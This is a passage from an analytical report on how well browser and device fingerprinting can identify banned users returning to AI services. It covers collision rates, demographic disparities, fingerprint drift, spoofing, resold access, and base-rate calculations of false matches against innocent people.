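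This is promising for telling devices apart, but a sample of 1,095 devices contains only about 600,000 pairs. Even if one in 600,000 random pairs shared a fingerprint, a sample of that size would contain no matches more than a third of the time. At the same rate, the average device on a service with 300 million devices would share its fingerprint with about 500 others.

Some of the variety may also be noise. Santos-Grueiro found that the results were less stable when the same participant came back. A signal that changes at random makes every device look unique but doesn't help a service recognise a device later.

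### Near-collisions

The uniqueness rates above count only exact matches. Approximate matching also links some devices that are merely similar.

Andriamilanto and colleagues compared the fingerprints in about 3.5 million pairs from different browsers and as many pairs from the same browser. Each fingerprint had 262 attributes, made up of 216 original ones and others derived from them. Fingerprints from two different browsers matched on 127 attributes on average, while two successive fingerprints from one browser matched on 249. But some pairs from different browsers matched on as many as 253.

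The researchers found that the two kinds of error were equally common when the service required 232 identical attributes. At that threshold, it would wrongly link 0.61% of the pairs from different browsers, or about 1 in 160, and fail to link 0.61% of the pairs from the same browser. They call this accuracy close to perfect, which is fair for a login, but it is far too low for searching a blocklist of thousands of devices.

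Most of these browsers were unique when compared exactly, so the experiment shows how much tolerating differences between fingerprints can increase false matches. A stricter threshold or weighted attributes would reduce them.

### Whose devices look alike

Owners of popular phones are the largest group at risk of sharing a fingerprint. Manufacturers sell millions of identical handsets, whose owners can't change the graphics chip or screen and seldom install fonts. In the French data, phone fingerprints were unique half as often as those of desktop computers. Phones made up only 13% of the fingerprints, so the overall uniqueness rate of 81% mostly describes desktops.

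A service whose customers mostly use iPhones will probably see more collisions than the French figures suggest, because about 84% of the mobile browsers in that data ran on Android and only 5% on iOS. Android phones are easier to tell apart because many companies make them, in many models. On the other hand, Andriamilanto and colleagues did not collect readings from phones' motion sensors, which might have separated some identical models.

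Schools and offices create a second group of matching devices. An IT department may buy 200 identical computers, install the same software on all of them and update them on the same night. Andriamilanto and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a university's standardised browsers are hard to tell apart, and they found signs of such fleets in their own data. Some visits shared an IP address and a fingerprint but alternated between two cookies, most likely because they came from two identical machines on the same network.

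If an AI service banned a student for breaking its rules on a computer in a university lab of 200 identical machines, the other 199 could show the same fingerprint and the same IP address. Anyone who signed up on one of them would then look like the banned student, even if the service checked both.

Some browsers deliberately cause collisions by reporting a standard value instead of the real one, or by rounding it, as they do with the amount of memory. Tor Browser goes furthest and tries to make all its users look alike. Even the modest changes of using generic browser headers and removing plug-ins reduced the uniqueness of desktop fingerprints by 36% in a simulation by AmIUnique's researchers. Browsers can also protect users by adding random noise, but this mostly causes missed matches rather than collisions.

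AI agents that operate a browser for someone could form another group. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports identical browser fingerprints for three of them, OpenAI's Atlas Agent, Anthropic's Claude and the open-source tool Browser Use. The agents probably matched because they ran on the same machines, since the number of fingerprints for each agent running on a local computer closely followed the number of computers in the test. The result therefore doesn't show that all their users share a fingerprint. An agent that ran on its provider's standard servers would be more of a problem, because thousands of customers could appear to be using one device.

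### Differences by age, income and gender

Unlike the earlier large studies, Berke and colleagues' study asked participants about themselves. It recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Members of a small group might seem unusual just because a sample contained few people like them, so the researchers compared groups by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,800 people with equal numbers from each group.

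| Group | Unique, in balanced samples | Average anonymity set, in full data |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 82.1% | 3.4 |
| Women | 73.5% | 5.8 |
| Aged 18–24 | 75.1% | 5.5 |
| Aged 65 or over | 84.5% | 2.4 |
| Household income under $25,000 | 82.6% | 3.5 |
| Household income $150,000 or more | 72.6% | 6.8 |

Uniqueness steadily rose with age and fell with income. Black participants had slightly less distinctive fingerprints than white participants (76.0% against 78.5%), but their anonymity sets did not clearly differ in size. An apparent difference between Hispanic and other participants disappeared in the balanced samples.

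Graphics hardware seems to explain part of the pattern. Men had more unusual graphics cards and screen sizes than women, and people on low incomes had more unusual graphics cards than the wealthiest participants. The most common graphics value in the data was "Apple GPU". Wealthier people may own more Apple devices, which would make their fingerprints less distinctive, though the study did not test this.

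Unique fingerprints make people easier to track, and Berke and colleagues found that older and poorer people are more likely to have them. But people who share a fingerprint with others are more likely to be mistaken for a banned user. In the study, the average woman shared her fingerprint with 4.8 other participants and the average man with 2.4, so if a blocklist contained a random selection of devices, women would be about twice as likely as men to match one by accident. Young and well-off people would also match more often.

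But banned users are not a random sample. If most of them had gaming computers with unusual graphics cards, women with ordinary laptops would rarely match them. If most used recent iPhones, well-off people might match them even more often than the table suggests. A company would have to compare the fingerprints on its blocklist with those of its customers to find out who was at risk.

The study did not measure the other cause of false matches, people sharing a device. If poorer households share devices more often, they could have more false matches overall despite fewer collisions.

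Only 345 participants, about 4% of the sample, were 65 or over, compared with 23% of American adults. A third of the people who took the survey refused to share their browser data, and women refused slightly more often than men. These gaps make the exact percentages less reliable than the direction of the age and income trends.

### From a sample to hundreds of millions of users

A uniqueness rate applies only to the dataset it was measured in. A browser whose fingerprint is unique among 8,400 browsers may share it with many others among 100 million.

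The collision probability carries over better to larger populations, because it does not rise or fall with sample size alone. If 1 in 2,300 pairs of devices match in a representative sample, about 1 in 2,300 should match in the whole population. At that rate, if a service had 100 million American users and used the same 13 attributes as Berke and colleagues, the average user would share a fingerprint with about 43,000 others, even though 60% of the people in the sample had unique fingerprints. A few very common devices would account for most of these matches, and many users would have far fewer.

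Collecting more attributes would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. Between the 60th day and the last day of the French study, the uniqueness rate rose from 85.0% to 86.0% for desktops and fell from 42.4% to 42.1% for phones, although about 5,000 new browsers arrived each day. This suggests that with 216 attributes, the uniqueness rate may level off instead of falling towards zero. However, the study covered two million browsers, and the pattern may not hold for a service with 300 million.

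To calculate its false-match rate, the service needs the right collision probability, as well as how many devices are on its blocklist, how common those devices are, how strictly it compares fingerprints and how often people share a device.

An AI company could measure the first part itself by taking a random sample of 100,000 devices that it can already tell apart, for example through stored identifiers, and counting how many pairs its system links. The sample would contain about five billion pairs, enough to detect even rare collisions. The company could also run the same system on its blocklist to find out whether banned users' devices are unusually common or rare.

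### Vendors' accuracy claims

Companies that sell fingerprinting often advertise an accuracy percentage. The vendor Fingerprint claimed 60% accuracy for FingerprintJS, its open-source script. Berke and colleagues used the script to collect many of the attributes in their study, found that 60.2% of participants had unique fingerprints, and noted that this matched the vendor's figure.

The match only weakly supports the claim. A uniqueness rate depends on sample size, and with 1,800 participants the same method would have given about 78%. The researchers also chose their own 13 attributes, and because they collected each person's fingerprint only once, they could not test whether the script would recognise a returning browser. They used a 2023 version of the script, not the company's commercial product, which combines more signals.

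Outsiders have found such tools hard to assess. In 2021 Andriamilanto and colleagues complained that companies selling fingerprint checks for logins did not document which attributes they used or how distinctive and stable the fingerprints were.

If only 1% of sign-ups came from banned users, a system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. A buyer would therefore need separate figures for false and missed matches, from a test on devices whose owners the tester knows. The test should include many identical phones and office laptops, because almost any product would look good on a varied set of machines.

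## How often does a banned user's device go unrecognised?

A unique fingerprint can still fail to identify a returning device, because it may have changed since the last visit. In a long-running study at FAU, a German university, 95.1% of fingerprints were unique among the participants, but only 26.7% were both unique and stable over time. AI companies have published no figures on how often they fail to recognise a banned user's device, so the closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary browsers, whose fingerprints change without any attempt to evade detection, and of deliberately disguised bots.

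### How fast fingerprints change

Vekaria and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of fingerprints changed within ten days. It probably comes from the *FP-Stalker* volunteers, since Şamlıoğlu and colleagues attribute nearly the same result to that study. Individual attributes changed at very different speeds. According to Vastel and colleagues, the median browser kept the same canvas image for 290 days and never changed its screen resolution, but in the least stable tenth of browsers the resolution changed at least every three days or so.

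Li and Cao (2020), in *Who Touched My Browser Fingerprint?*, studied a more ordinary population, the visitors to a European website. They collected fingerprints from 1.3 million browsers on every page of the site for eight months, up to July 2018. About half of the browsers that visited three or four times kept the same fingerprint throughout. The share was lower among more frequent visitors but levelled off at about a third. If banned users' browsers behaved like these, even exact matching would recognise a fair number of them.

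Li and Cao also sorted 960,853 changes by cause.

| Cause | Share of all changes |
|---|---|
| Something the user did | 31.1% |
| Browser update | 19.7% |
| Other software or settings on the device | 11.9% |
| Operating system update | 11.3% |
| More than one of these | 26.1% |

Most of the user actions were routine. Private browsing accounted for about 13% of all changes, moving to another time zone for 6%, and zooming in or out for 5%. Other software caused some changes too. Installing Microsoft Office adds fonts, for example, and an update to Samsung's browser redrew a smiling-face emoji, which changed the canvas image in Chrome on the same phone.

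A banned user can break a match by accident, for example by opening a private window to get away from the old login without knowing that it also changes the fingerprint. These accidents would happen to some people much more than others. User actions alone caused 31% of the fingerprint changes but affected only 13% of the browsers, which suggests that the same people repeatedly travel, zoom or open private windows.

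Cookies would not reliably identify the devices that fingerprinting misses. About 32% of the browsers in the study had lost or cleared their cookies at least once, largely because of private browsing and Safari's automatic deletion of tracking cookies. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) notes that web tracking in general has this problem over long periods, because people delete cookies, internet providers reassign IP addresses, and fingerprint attributes change.

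### Following a device through its changes

Linking algorithms can recognise a browser despite some of this change. Vastel and colleagues report that FP-Stalker could follow a browser for 54 days on average, and about a quarter of browsers for more than 100 days. Their data covered only 1,905 browsers, and the algorithm did worse when Li and Cao ran it on a much larger dataset.

Li and Cao measured its F1-score, which combines precision, P, with recall, R, the share of true links that the algorithm finds:

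F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

As the number of stored fingerprints grew from 100,000 to one million, the F1-score of the rule-based version fell from 86.1% to 75.9%, even though the test allowed ten candidates per fingerprint. If precision and recall were equal, the lower score would mean that it missed about a quarter of returning browsers. Its searches also slowed from about a tenth of a second to one second each, which is too slow for the advertising auctions Li and Cao had in mind but would hardly matter at sign-up. The machine-learning version could not handle more than 300,000 fingerprints.

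Recognising a device after a ban is harder than these tests in one important respect, because the service may not see the device again until its owner returns. FP-Stalker tracks a browser through regular visits, so each new fingerprint usually differs only slightly from the last. After a ban, the service may have to account for all the changes since then at once. Someone who signs up again the same evening should be easy to recognise, but after six months the same laptop may have had several browser updates, a system upgrade and a new set of fonts.

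Looser matching can recover some of these devices, but it also lets in more strangers. Suppose a service gives each pair of fingerprints a difference score, D, and declares a match if D is no greater than a threshold, t. Its error rates are then

missed matches = P(D > t, if the devices are the same)

false matches per comparison = P(D ≤ t, if the devices are different).

The trade-off between missed and false matches worsens as the scores of returning devices overlap more with those of strangers' devices. This overlap grows over time because a banned user's device scores higher as it changes, while strangers' devices score about the same. A threshold loose enough to catch someone after six months will therefore be needlessly loose for someone who returns the next day. A service could start with a strict threshold and relax it as the blocklist entry ages, but it would then make more false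 matches on its oldest and least reliable evidence.

Loosening the matching threshold also helps less and less. Şamlıoğlu and colleagues tested their scoring method on about 28,000 users of a Turkish technology company's website. Without any linking, a fingerprint lasted 19.1 days on average. Thresholds of 10, 40 and 80 extended this to 40.6, 55.7 and 57.6 days, so the last doubling added only about two days. Estimated precision was over 98% at a threshold of 40 and stayed above 94% at higher ones. But the test excluded phones and compared each fingerprint only with earlier ones from the same user's account, so a wrong link could only confuse two browsers on one account. Precision would probably be much lower against a blocklist of other people's devices.

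Better rules can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. Li and Cao found that FP-Stalker lost track of a phone when its owner requested the desktop version of a website, because the user agent then looked like a Linux computer's. It also wrongly linked two computers with different numbers of processor cores, and two Samsung phones of different models. Someone who knows how devices work would avoid these errors, because a user can change a browser setting but not a phone's model. Li and Cao recommend building this knowledge into the algorithms. They also suggest using browser release dates, because most Firefox users' fingerprints change soon after a new version comes out.

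A cruder remedy is to ignore the attributes that change most. Pugliese, Riess and colleagues (2020) removed version numbers and chose stable attributes, and Şamlıoğlu and colleagues credit them with doubling FP-Stalker's average tracking time. Li and Cao object that more devices look the same without version numbers. Like a looser threshold, this approach recognises more returning devices but risks mistaking other devices for them.

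### Browsers that hide the device

Some browsers deliberately make devices harder to recognise, either by making them look alike or by randomising what they report. Tor Browser makes devices look alike, and Firefox does so to some extent, for example by hiding the exact model of the graphics card. This works only if nothing else reveals the model, and Li and Cao could still trace 32% of the distinct 3D test images from Firefox to a single type of card.

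A device with standardised values can still match a banned user's, but the match is much weaker evidence because many strangers' devices would match as well. A service will miss banned users if it ignores these matches and flag strangers if it acts on them.

Randomising a device's attributes stops its new fingerprint from matching the old one. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found in tests that Brave alters six attributes: the canvas image, audio output, plug-in list, screen resolution, memory and number of processor cores. The same browser, with the same cookie, could report a different amount of memory from one request to the next. An exact hash containing any of these values would soon stop matching. A service could ignore all six and compare the rest, but more devices would then share a fingerprint. If it could tell that the device was running Brave, it would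 at least have a smaller group to search, since Brave has only about 1% of the market.

Firefox now combines the two approaches. Since Mozilla extended its protections in 2025, Firefox's private windows and strict mode have reported a standard number of processor cores and added random data to canvas images that a website reads back. Apple has added noise to canvas and audio output in Safari's private windows since 2023. Venugopalan and colleagues found that, in ordinary use, Safari protected people by blocking trackers' requests and did not change the attributes. Such blocking should hinder an AI company less if it collects the signals on its own sign-up page.

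Safari may still make fingerprints harder to link. When Şamlıoğlu and colleagues tested their method, fingerprints it had treated as out of date reappeared far more often among student volunteers than among the technology company's users. Safari was more common among the students, and the researchers suspect its privacy features are the cause, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a banned user on Safari could go unrecognised without knowing about fingerprinting.

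### Signals from the hardware

A signal from the hardware itself should survive browser updates and might survive a change of browser. *FP-Inconsistent* cites several techniques that aim to distinguish even devices with identical hardware and software, such as matching office computers. One of them, *DRAWNAPART* (2022), adds a graphics-processor signal to the machine-learning version of FP-Stalker to track browsers for longer. Its researchers first had to rebuild FP-Stalker, and noted that it had become less effective because browsers no longer supported Flash. An AI company would also have to update its matching system as browsers change.

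*Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly* (Guri and Fibert, 2025) proposes a newer method for identifying returning devices. WebAssembly lets a web page run code at close to the speed of installed software, which makes small differences in timing easier to measure. Guri and Fibert timed 20 tasks in 158 browser installations, on 25 physical devices and a number of virtual machines.

Guri and Fibert's main result is a way to tell types of browser apart. Two of the tasks they timed ran several times slower in Chrome and Edge than in Firefox, except on iPhones and iPads. Using this difference, they correctly sorted 141 of 142 browsers, or 99.29%, into those built on Chromium (the software underlying both Chrome and Edge) and those that were not. This figure is not the chance of recognising a banned person's laptop, and it could be lower on new browsers because they chose the cut-off values from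 the same browsers they then sorted. A service doesn't usually need timing tests to tell Chrome from Firefox, because the user agent already names the browser, but the method could be useful when the user agent is false.

The evidence on WebGPU is limited for a different reason. Santos-Grueiro found that the computed outputs stayed the same within each of 1,127 completed runs, but a run is a single visit. Only 80 stored identifiers appeared more than once, so the study had few returning browsers on which to test whether the signal lasts. The most informative test for bans would follow several thousand devices, including many identical ones, through a year of graphics-driver updates and system upgrades.

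### Deliberate disguise

Most measurements of spoofing come from research on bots. Wu, Sun and colleagues (*Him of Many Faces*, 2023) studied browser fingerprints from 14 commercial websites and warned that an adversary can keep changing a fingerprint to avoid a block. Venugopalan and colleagues point out a weakness in that study: it relied on a commercial detector to decide which visitors were bots. Any bot that fooled the detector would have counted as a person.

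*FP-Inconsistent* avoided this problem by buying bot traffic. The researchers paid 20 services that advertised realistic traffic and gave each one a different address on a test website. Nobody else knew the addresses, so every request to them had to come from a bot. Between September and November 2023, the website received 507,080 requests and passed them to two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD (from the makers of FingerprintJS).

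| | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the vendor advertised | 99% | 99.5% |
| Requests that evaded detection | 44.56% | 52.93% |
| Evaded after a consistency check | 23.12% | 29.14% |
| Reduction in evasion | 48.11% | 44.95% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two evasion rates, but its detailed results support the order in the table. Both rates are averages, and results varied widely between services. DataDome missed under 3% of one service's requests and 97% of another's, while BotD missed almost none from one service and every request from three others. One service also sent nearly a quarter of all the traffic, so a different mix of bots could have produced very different averages.

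The consistency check looks for fingerprints that no real device would have. For example, iPhones come with only 12 screen resolutions, but bots claiming to be iPhones reported 83. Venugopalan and colleagues searched their data for pairs of attributes with suspiciously many combinations, and wrote rules to flag the impossible ones. They also looked for changes that a real device could not make over time, such as a different number of processor cores under the same cookie. Contradictions within a single fingerprint accounted for nearly all of the check's detections. On their own, the comparisons over time caught only about one percentage point more of the bots.

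Rules built from 80% of the requests worked almost as well on the other 20%, but both sets came from the same 20 services over the same three months. This test does not show how the rules would perform against an operator who had read the paper, and Venugopalan and colleagues accept that bots could evade the rules by keeping all their attributes consistent.

To find out how often the check wrongly flags real people, Venugopalan and colleagues shared another secret address with students at their university. The check correctly passed 96.84% of 2,206 requests, its true negative rate, and wrongly flagged the other 3.16%, about 70 requests. If each request came from a different person, about 3% of real users would be flagged. The researchers suspect that some students were experimenting with tools that change the user agent, which people outside a university may do less often. The check also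 flagged every request from Tor Browser, because the browser's reported time zone did not match its IP address. The researchers suggest giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots, instead of blocking them. That makes sense for bots, but a banned person can solve a CAPTCHA as easily as anyone else.

Bots are an imperfect stand-in for banned people, so the study's evasion rates could be too high or too low. They may be too high for ordinary banned users, because the services in the study sell evasion, whereas a student banned from a chatbot may never have thought about fingerprints. But they could be too low for people who do try to disguise a device. A bot has to pass for a normal visitor in every respect, while a banned user only has to stop looking like one particular device. Venugopalan and colleagues observe that changing any attribute makes it harder to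 link a person's visits but doesn't necessarily hide a bot.

A blocklist match links a device to a banned user, while a consistency check can show only that someone is disguising a device. That person may be a banned user or may simply dislike being tracked.

Spoofing can also harm a third person. Any website a person visits can collect their device's fingerprint. If someone copied that fingerprint and then misused an AI service, the service would blocklist the victim's fingerprint, and the victim might later be refused an account without knowing why. How often this happens is unknown.

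Websites can partly protect logins against copied fingerprints. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* describes tests, such as canvas drawings, whose instructions a website can change so that a recording of an old answer is useless. This defence is poorly suited to bans, because a service can compare a newcomer with a banned device only on drawings that the device made before the ban took effect.

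### New devices and resold access

A service can also miss a banned user who disguises nothing, such as someone banned on a laptop who signs up again on a phone. In Li and Cao's data, about 14% of users visited the same website from more than one device or browser within eight months, and many more presumably owned a second device but didn't use it on that website. The service could blocklist both devices if the banned account had already used both, but a new or borrowed device would have no recorded connection with the ban.

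Businesses now resell access to AI services, which hides the buyer's device from the AI company. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an investigation by the identity company Okta, which found sellers charging 70% to 90% less than the normal subscription price. Some of them open accounts in bulk to collect free credits, then pass their customers' prompts through those accounts. A configuration error at one such seller, which offered Anthropic's models, revealed nearly 900 active users. Closing the seller's accounts would cut off all its customers until it opened more.

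Other sellers deal in stolen accounts. Malicious software copies the session token, the data that keeps someone logged in, and whoever buys the token can use the account without a password. Okta analysed stolen data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and found thousands of tokens that still worked for major technology and AI companies. Kirk warns that misuse through stolen access is much harder to trace to its source. If a buyer used a stolen account for something dangerous, the service might also ban the account and add every device that had used it to a blocklist, including the real owner's.

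Okta sells products that protect accounts, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Kirk's figures show that a banned person could buy access this way, but he doesn't estimate how many buyers are banned users. The low prices would attract plenty of other people, and he thinks it highly probable that some are in China, where American models are not available.

### The case for stopping casual returners

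Device fingerprinting can still catch banned users who don't disguise their devices, even if others can evade it. Many may do no more than enter a new e-mail address on the same laptop a few minutes later. Their fingerprints would barely have changed, so a service could recognise them with a strict threshold and make relatively few false matches. Ordinary people seem to disguise their devices only rarely. Li and Cao found contradictory attributes in fewer than 1% of browsers, and the main cause was people requesting the desktop version of a website on a phone. Banned users have more reason to hide, but some won't know that the company compares devices.

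Bot research gives this argument some support. Venugopalan and colleagues cite an experiment in which machine learning detected simple bots with 95% precision and 97% recall, but was only 55% accurate against bots that changed their fingerprints. A ban might likewise work well against people who make no effort to evade it. The rest would have to find another device or learn how to disguise the one they have.

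Getting back in may cost little, though. Many people already have a second device, and resold access can be cheaper than an official subscription, although the buyer has to trust an unknown seller with both money and prompts. A company might also turn away most returning spammers and still miss nearly everyone with a serious plan to hurt someone, if those people were the most determined to get back in. It isn't known whether they are, and dangerous people can also be careless.

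A company could start with returning users it had identified without fingerprints, for example because they reused a payment card. It could then check how many of their devices its system had recognised, and how long after the ban they came back. This would probably overstate how often the system recognises banned users' devices, because someone careless enough to reuse a card is also likely to reuse a laptop.

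An experiment would be more convincing. For low-risk bans, such as those for spam, the company could randomly choose half of the newly banned users and apply device matching only to them, with a step-up check for anyone it recognised. It would then compare how much repeat misuse came from each half over the next few months. It would need to identify that misuse through evidence other than fingerprints, such as reused cards or identical spam messages, because fingerprints would miss people who switched devices and make the measure look more effective than it was. A lasting difference between the two halves would show that the measure was worth having for that kind of misuse. If the difference disappeared after a week or two, most people had probably found another way in.

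## How many innocent people would a fingerprint ban catch?

Most fingerprint matches could be wrong even if two devices rarely share a fingerprint. Honest newcomers vastly outnumber returning banned users, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false matches than correct ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects attacks on computer networks, and concluded that the limiting factor is its false alarm rate. In a later version, Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who do by about 100 to one.

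### Calculating precision

For a ban, the equivalent of that 1% is precision, the share of matches that are returning banned users. Precision depends on four quantities: the share of sign-ups that come from returning banned users (π), the share of those users whom the service recognises (r), the number of devices on the blocklist (b), and the collision probability (q), which is the chance that two random devices share a fingerprint.

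Out of N sign-ups, the service then makes Nπr true matches. If an innocent newcomer has a chance f of matching at least one entry on the blocklist, it also makes N(1 − π)f false ones. Therefore

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

To find f, suppose that banned users own the same mix of devices as everyone else. If a newcomer's fingerprint appears on a share p of all devices, it differs from one random blocklist entry with probability 1 − p, and from all b entries with probability (1 − p)ᵇ. Averaging over all newcomers gives

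f = Σ p(1 − (1 − p)ᵇ),

where the sum runs over every fingerprint. A service needs to know how common each fingerprint is to calculate this, but it can find an upper limit from q alone:

f ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ᵇ.

The limit holds because p averages q across newcomers and the curve (1 − p)ᵇ bends upwards, so the curve's average is at least its value at q. When bq is small, the limit is close to bq, so doubling the blocklist roughly doubles the limit. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note on face recognition from the US standards agency, uses the same formula for the chance that an innocent face matches someone on a watchlist.

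### A million sign-ups

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI service receives a million sign-ups, 1,000 of them from returning banned users, and it recognises 60% of those. Its blocklist contains 10,000 devices, and its fingerprints are so detailed that only one in a million pairs of devices share the same one.

The service makes 600 true matches. Each of the 999,000 innocent newcomers has up to a 0.995% chance of matching something on the list, which gives up to 9,940 false matches. In the worst case, only 600 of 10,540 matches, or about 6%, would be correct. For at least half to be correct in that case, q would have to be below about one in 17 million.

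Even at 6% precision, this system would be 99% accurate, because it would correctly ignore nearly all innocent newcomers. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects to accuracy as a measure for this reason.

Someone also has to check the alerts. Erbacher calculates that if software wrongly flagged 0.37% of the data packets arriving at a large network, it would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst checked 12 alerts an hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. At the same pace, one reviewer would need about 880 hours, or 22 working weeks, to check the AI service's 10,540 matches.

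### The owners of common devices

The upper limit of 9,940 false matches is exact only if all fingerprints are equally common. The same q would also arise if one phone model made up 0.1% of all devices, every phone of that model had the same fingerprint, and every other device had a unique one. The chance that two random devices are both that model is 0.001², or one in a million.

| | All fingerprints equally common | One popular phone, all other devices unique |
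|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 9,940 | 999 |
| Precision | 6% | 38% |
| Risk for an owner of the popular phone | – | almost 100% |
| Risk for anyone else | 1% | almost none |

With one popular phone there are only a tenth as many false matches, but they all affect the same people. About ten of the 10,000 blocklisted devices would be that model, and one is enough for the service to flag every innocent owner of that model. If one of these owners bought a replacement of the same model, the service would flag them again.

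The service could delete that phone's fingerprint from its blocklist. This would remove all 999 false matches and lose, on average, less than one of the 600 true ones, but anyone banned on such a phone could then return on it freely. If all fingerprints were equally common, none would stand out as the one to delete. Real populations lie between these two cases, and phone owners probably bear more of the risk because their fingerprints are less distinctive.

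An innocent person's risk also depends on which groups make up the blocklist. NIST gives a version of the formula for separate groups, which multiplies the number of list entries from each group by the person's chance of matching any given one, then adds the results. Suppose iPhones collide only with other iPhones and Windows laptops only with other Windows laptops, each at a rate of two in a million pairs. If 8,000 of the 10,000 blocklisted devices are iPhones and the rest are Windows laptops, an innocent iPhone owner has a 1.6% chance of a false match and a laptop owner 0.4%. Iris scans seem to be fairer. NIST reports a widely held view that their false match rates don't depend on demographic group, in which case a list drawn mostly from one group wouldn't put innocent members of that group at higher risk.

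### Requiring a second signal

The service could require a second signal before acting, such as a connection from the banned user's home network. Suppose half of the true matches show this signal, but only one in 1,000 of the false ones do. That leaves 300 true matches and about 10 false ones, a precision of 97%. The ratio of true to false matches rises by a factor of 0.5 / 0.001, or 500, but the service now catches 30% of returning banned users instead of 60%.

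This calculation assumes that strangers with the banned user's fingerprint are no more likely than other strangers to share that user's network. That is false on a campus where identical computers share one IP address. If 200 of the 9,940 false matches came from computers on the banned user's campus network, precision would fall from 97% to 59%.

The service also can't simply use another reading from the same device as its second signal. Bacis and colleagues found that readings from one device overlap. Two laptops with the same graphics card, for example, will tend to give the same results on several graphics tests.

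*Guess Who?* paired fingerprints with IP addresses to correct its data. When two cookies had the same fingerprint and address, it treated them as one browser that had lost its cookie, which reduced 181,676 identifiers to 116,708. It made an exception when the cookies alternated, because that was a sign of two identical machines. This clue is less useful to a service enforcing a ban, because the owner of the banned account can no longer log in to it and show that they are still using a different machine.

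### How long to keep a device on the list

Blocklists can grow quickly. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, updated July 2026). That is more than 14 million in two years.

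Ban totals count accounts rather than devices, and one person can open many accounts. In *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, a talk by the payments company Stripe, a product manager describes a single user who created more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company. But a banned person may also have used a laptop, a phone and an office computer, each of which would add an entry to a device blocklist. Some bans are also mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 on appeal in the first half of 2026, and if it keeps a device blocklist, it would need to remove those people's devices.

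The next table repeats the invented example with blocklists of different sizes and everything else unchanged.

| Devices on the blocklist | False matches, at most | Precision, at least | Precision with the second signal, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 38% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,940 | 6% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 0.6% | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 631,000 | 0.1% | 32% |

The table is too pessimistic in one way, because a service that bans ten times as many people will probably see more of them return. If returning users and blocklist entries both grew tenfold, precision would stay near 6%, though the service would flag ten times as many innocent people. Old entries are a larger danger to precision, because they produce false matches for as long as they stay on the list, even after most of the banned users who were going to return have done so.

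The best evidence on how soon people return after a ban comes from Wikipedia. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of accounts, each a banned account and the next one the same person opened. The median gap was 4 days and 20 hours, but gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days.

Suppose a service bans 1,000 devices a day, and half of the banned users who return do so within five days. If the service deletes entries after five days, its list holds 5,000 devices and flags at most 0.5% of innocent newcomers. If it keeps them for a year, the list holds 365,000 devices and may flag up to 31%. The longer list could produce about 60 times as many false matches but at most twice as many true ones. The actual increase in true matches would be smaller, because fingerprints change and older entries match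 fewer of their owners.

Wikipedia's delays may be misleadingly short because the study included only accounts that moderators had identified, and moderators may be less likely to connect someone who waits a year and returns with a new username and different interests. A service could therefore set different expiry dates for different bans. If it had banned 1,000 people for threatening violence and 300,000 for spam, it could keep the device fingerprints of those banned for threats for years without much effect on the total, and delete the spammers' after a week or two.

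### When two people use one device

Even a perfect fingerprint would flag innocent people who use shared or second-hand devices, such as family computers and school laptops. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on identity security, lists shared devices among the conditions in which checks for ban evasion tend to fail.

If s is the share of innocent sign-ups that come from a blocklisted device, then f can't fall below s, and

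precision ≤ πr / (πr + (1 − π)s).

Suppose 500 of the 999,000 innocent newcomers in the invented example sign up on a device that a banned person has used. Even if no two devices shared a fingerprint, the service would correctly match 600 banned people and wrongly match 500 innocent ones, a precision of 55%.

Requiring a network match as a second signal can make this worse. Of those 500 people, perhaps 400 live or study with the banned user and share their network, while the other 100 bought a second-hand device and live elsewhere. The requirement removes the 100 buyers, but also half of the true matches. The service is left with 300 true matches and 400 false ones, and its precision falls from 55% to 43%. A network match helps rule out strangers with similar phones, but it can't distinguish a banned user from people who share their network.

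A fingerprint ban can also block people who buy second-hand devices. A factory reset deletes cookies and other stored identifiers, but it doesn't change the graphics chip or the screen. The better a fingerprint captures lasting hardware traits, the more reliably it will still match a laptop after it changes hands. Letting ban entries expire helps, because the older an entry is, the more likely the device is to have a new owner.

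A service can avoid some of these errors by checking who else uses a device before adding it to the blocklist. If ten accounts in good standing regularly log in from one computer, it may belong to a library or a large family. But the person with 86,000 accounts presumably also used the same devices for many of them, so the service can't tell a library from a fraudster by the number of accounts alone. It would also have to look at whether anyone had paid for the accounts, how old they were and what people used them for.

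### Error figures from other platforms

Social networks and game companies have been banning people for much longer than AI companies have, but they seem to have published very little about how often they link the wrong accounts. Niverthi and colleagues provide some of the few detailed figures. Their method compares which pages two accounts edited, when they were active and how their owners wrote, but it uses no device data.

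One classifier for recognising returning users after three edits had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it would score a random evader higher than a random honest newcomer 85% of the time. Once an account was in trouble for bad behaviour, the AUC for telling evaders from other malicious users was 0.90.

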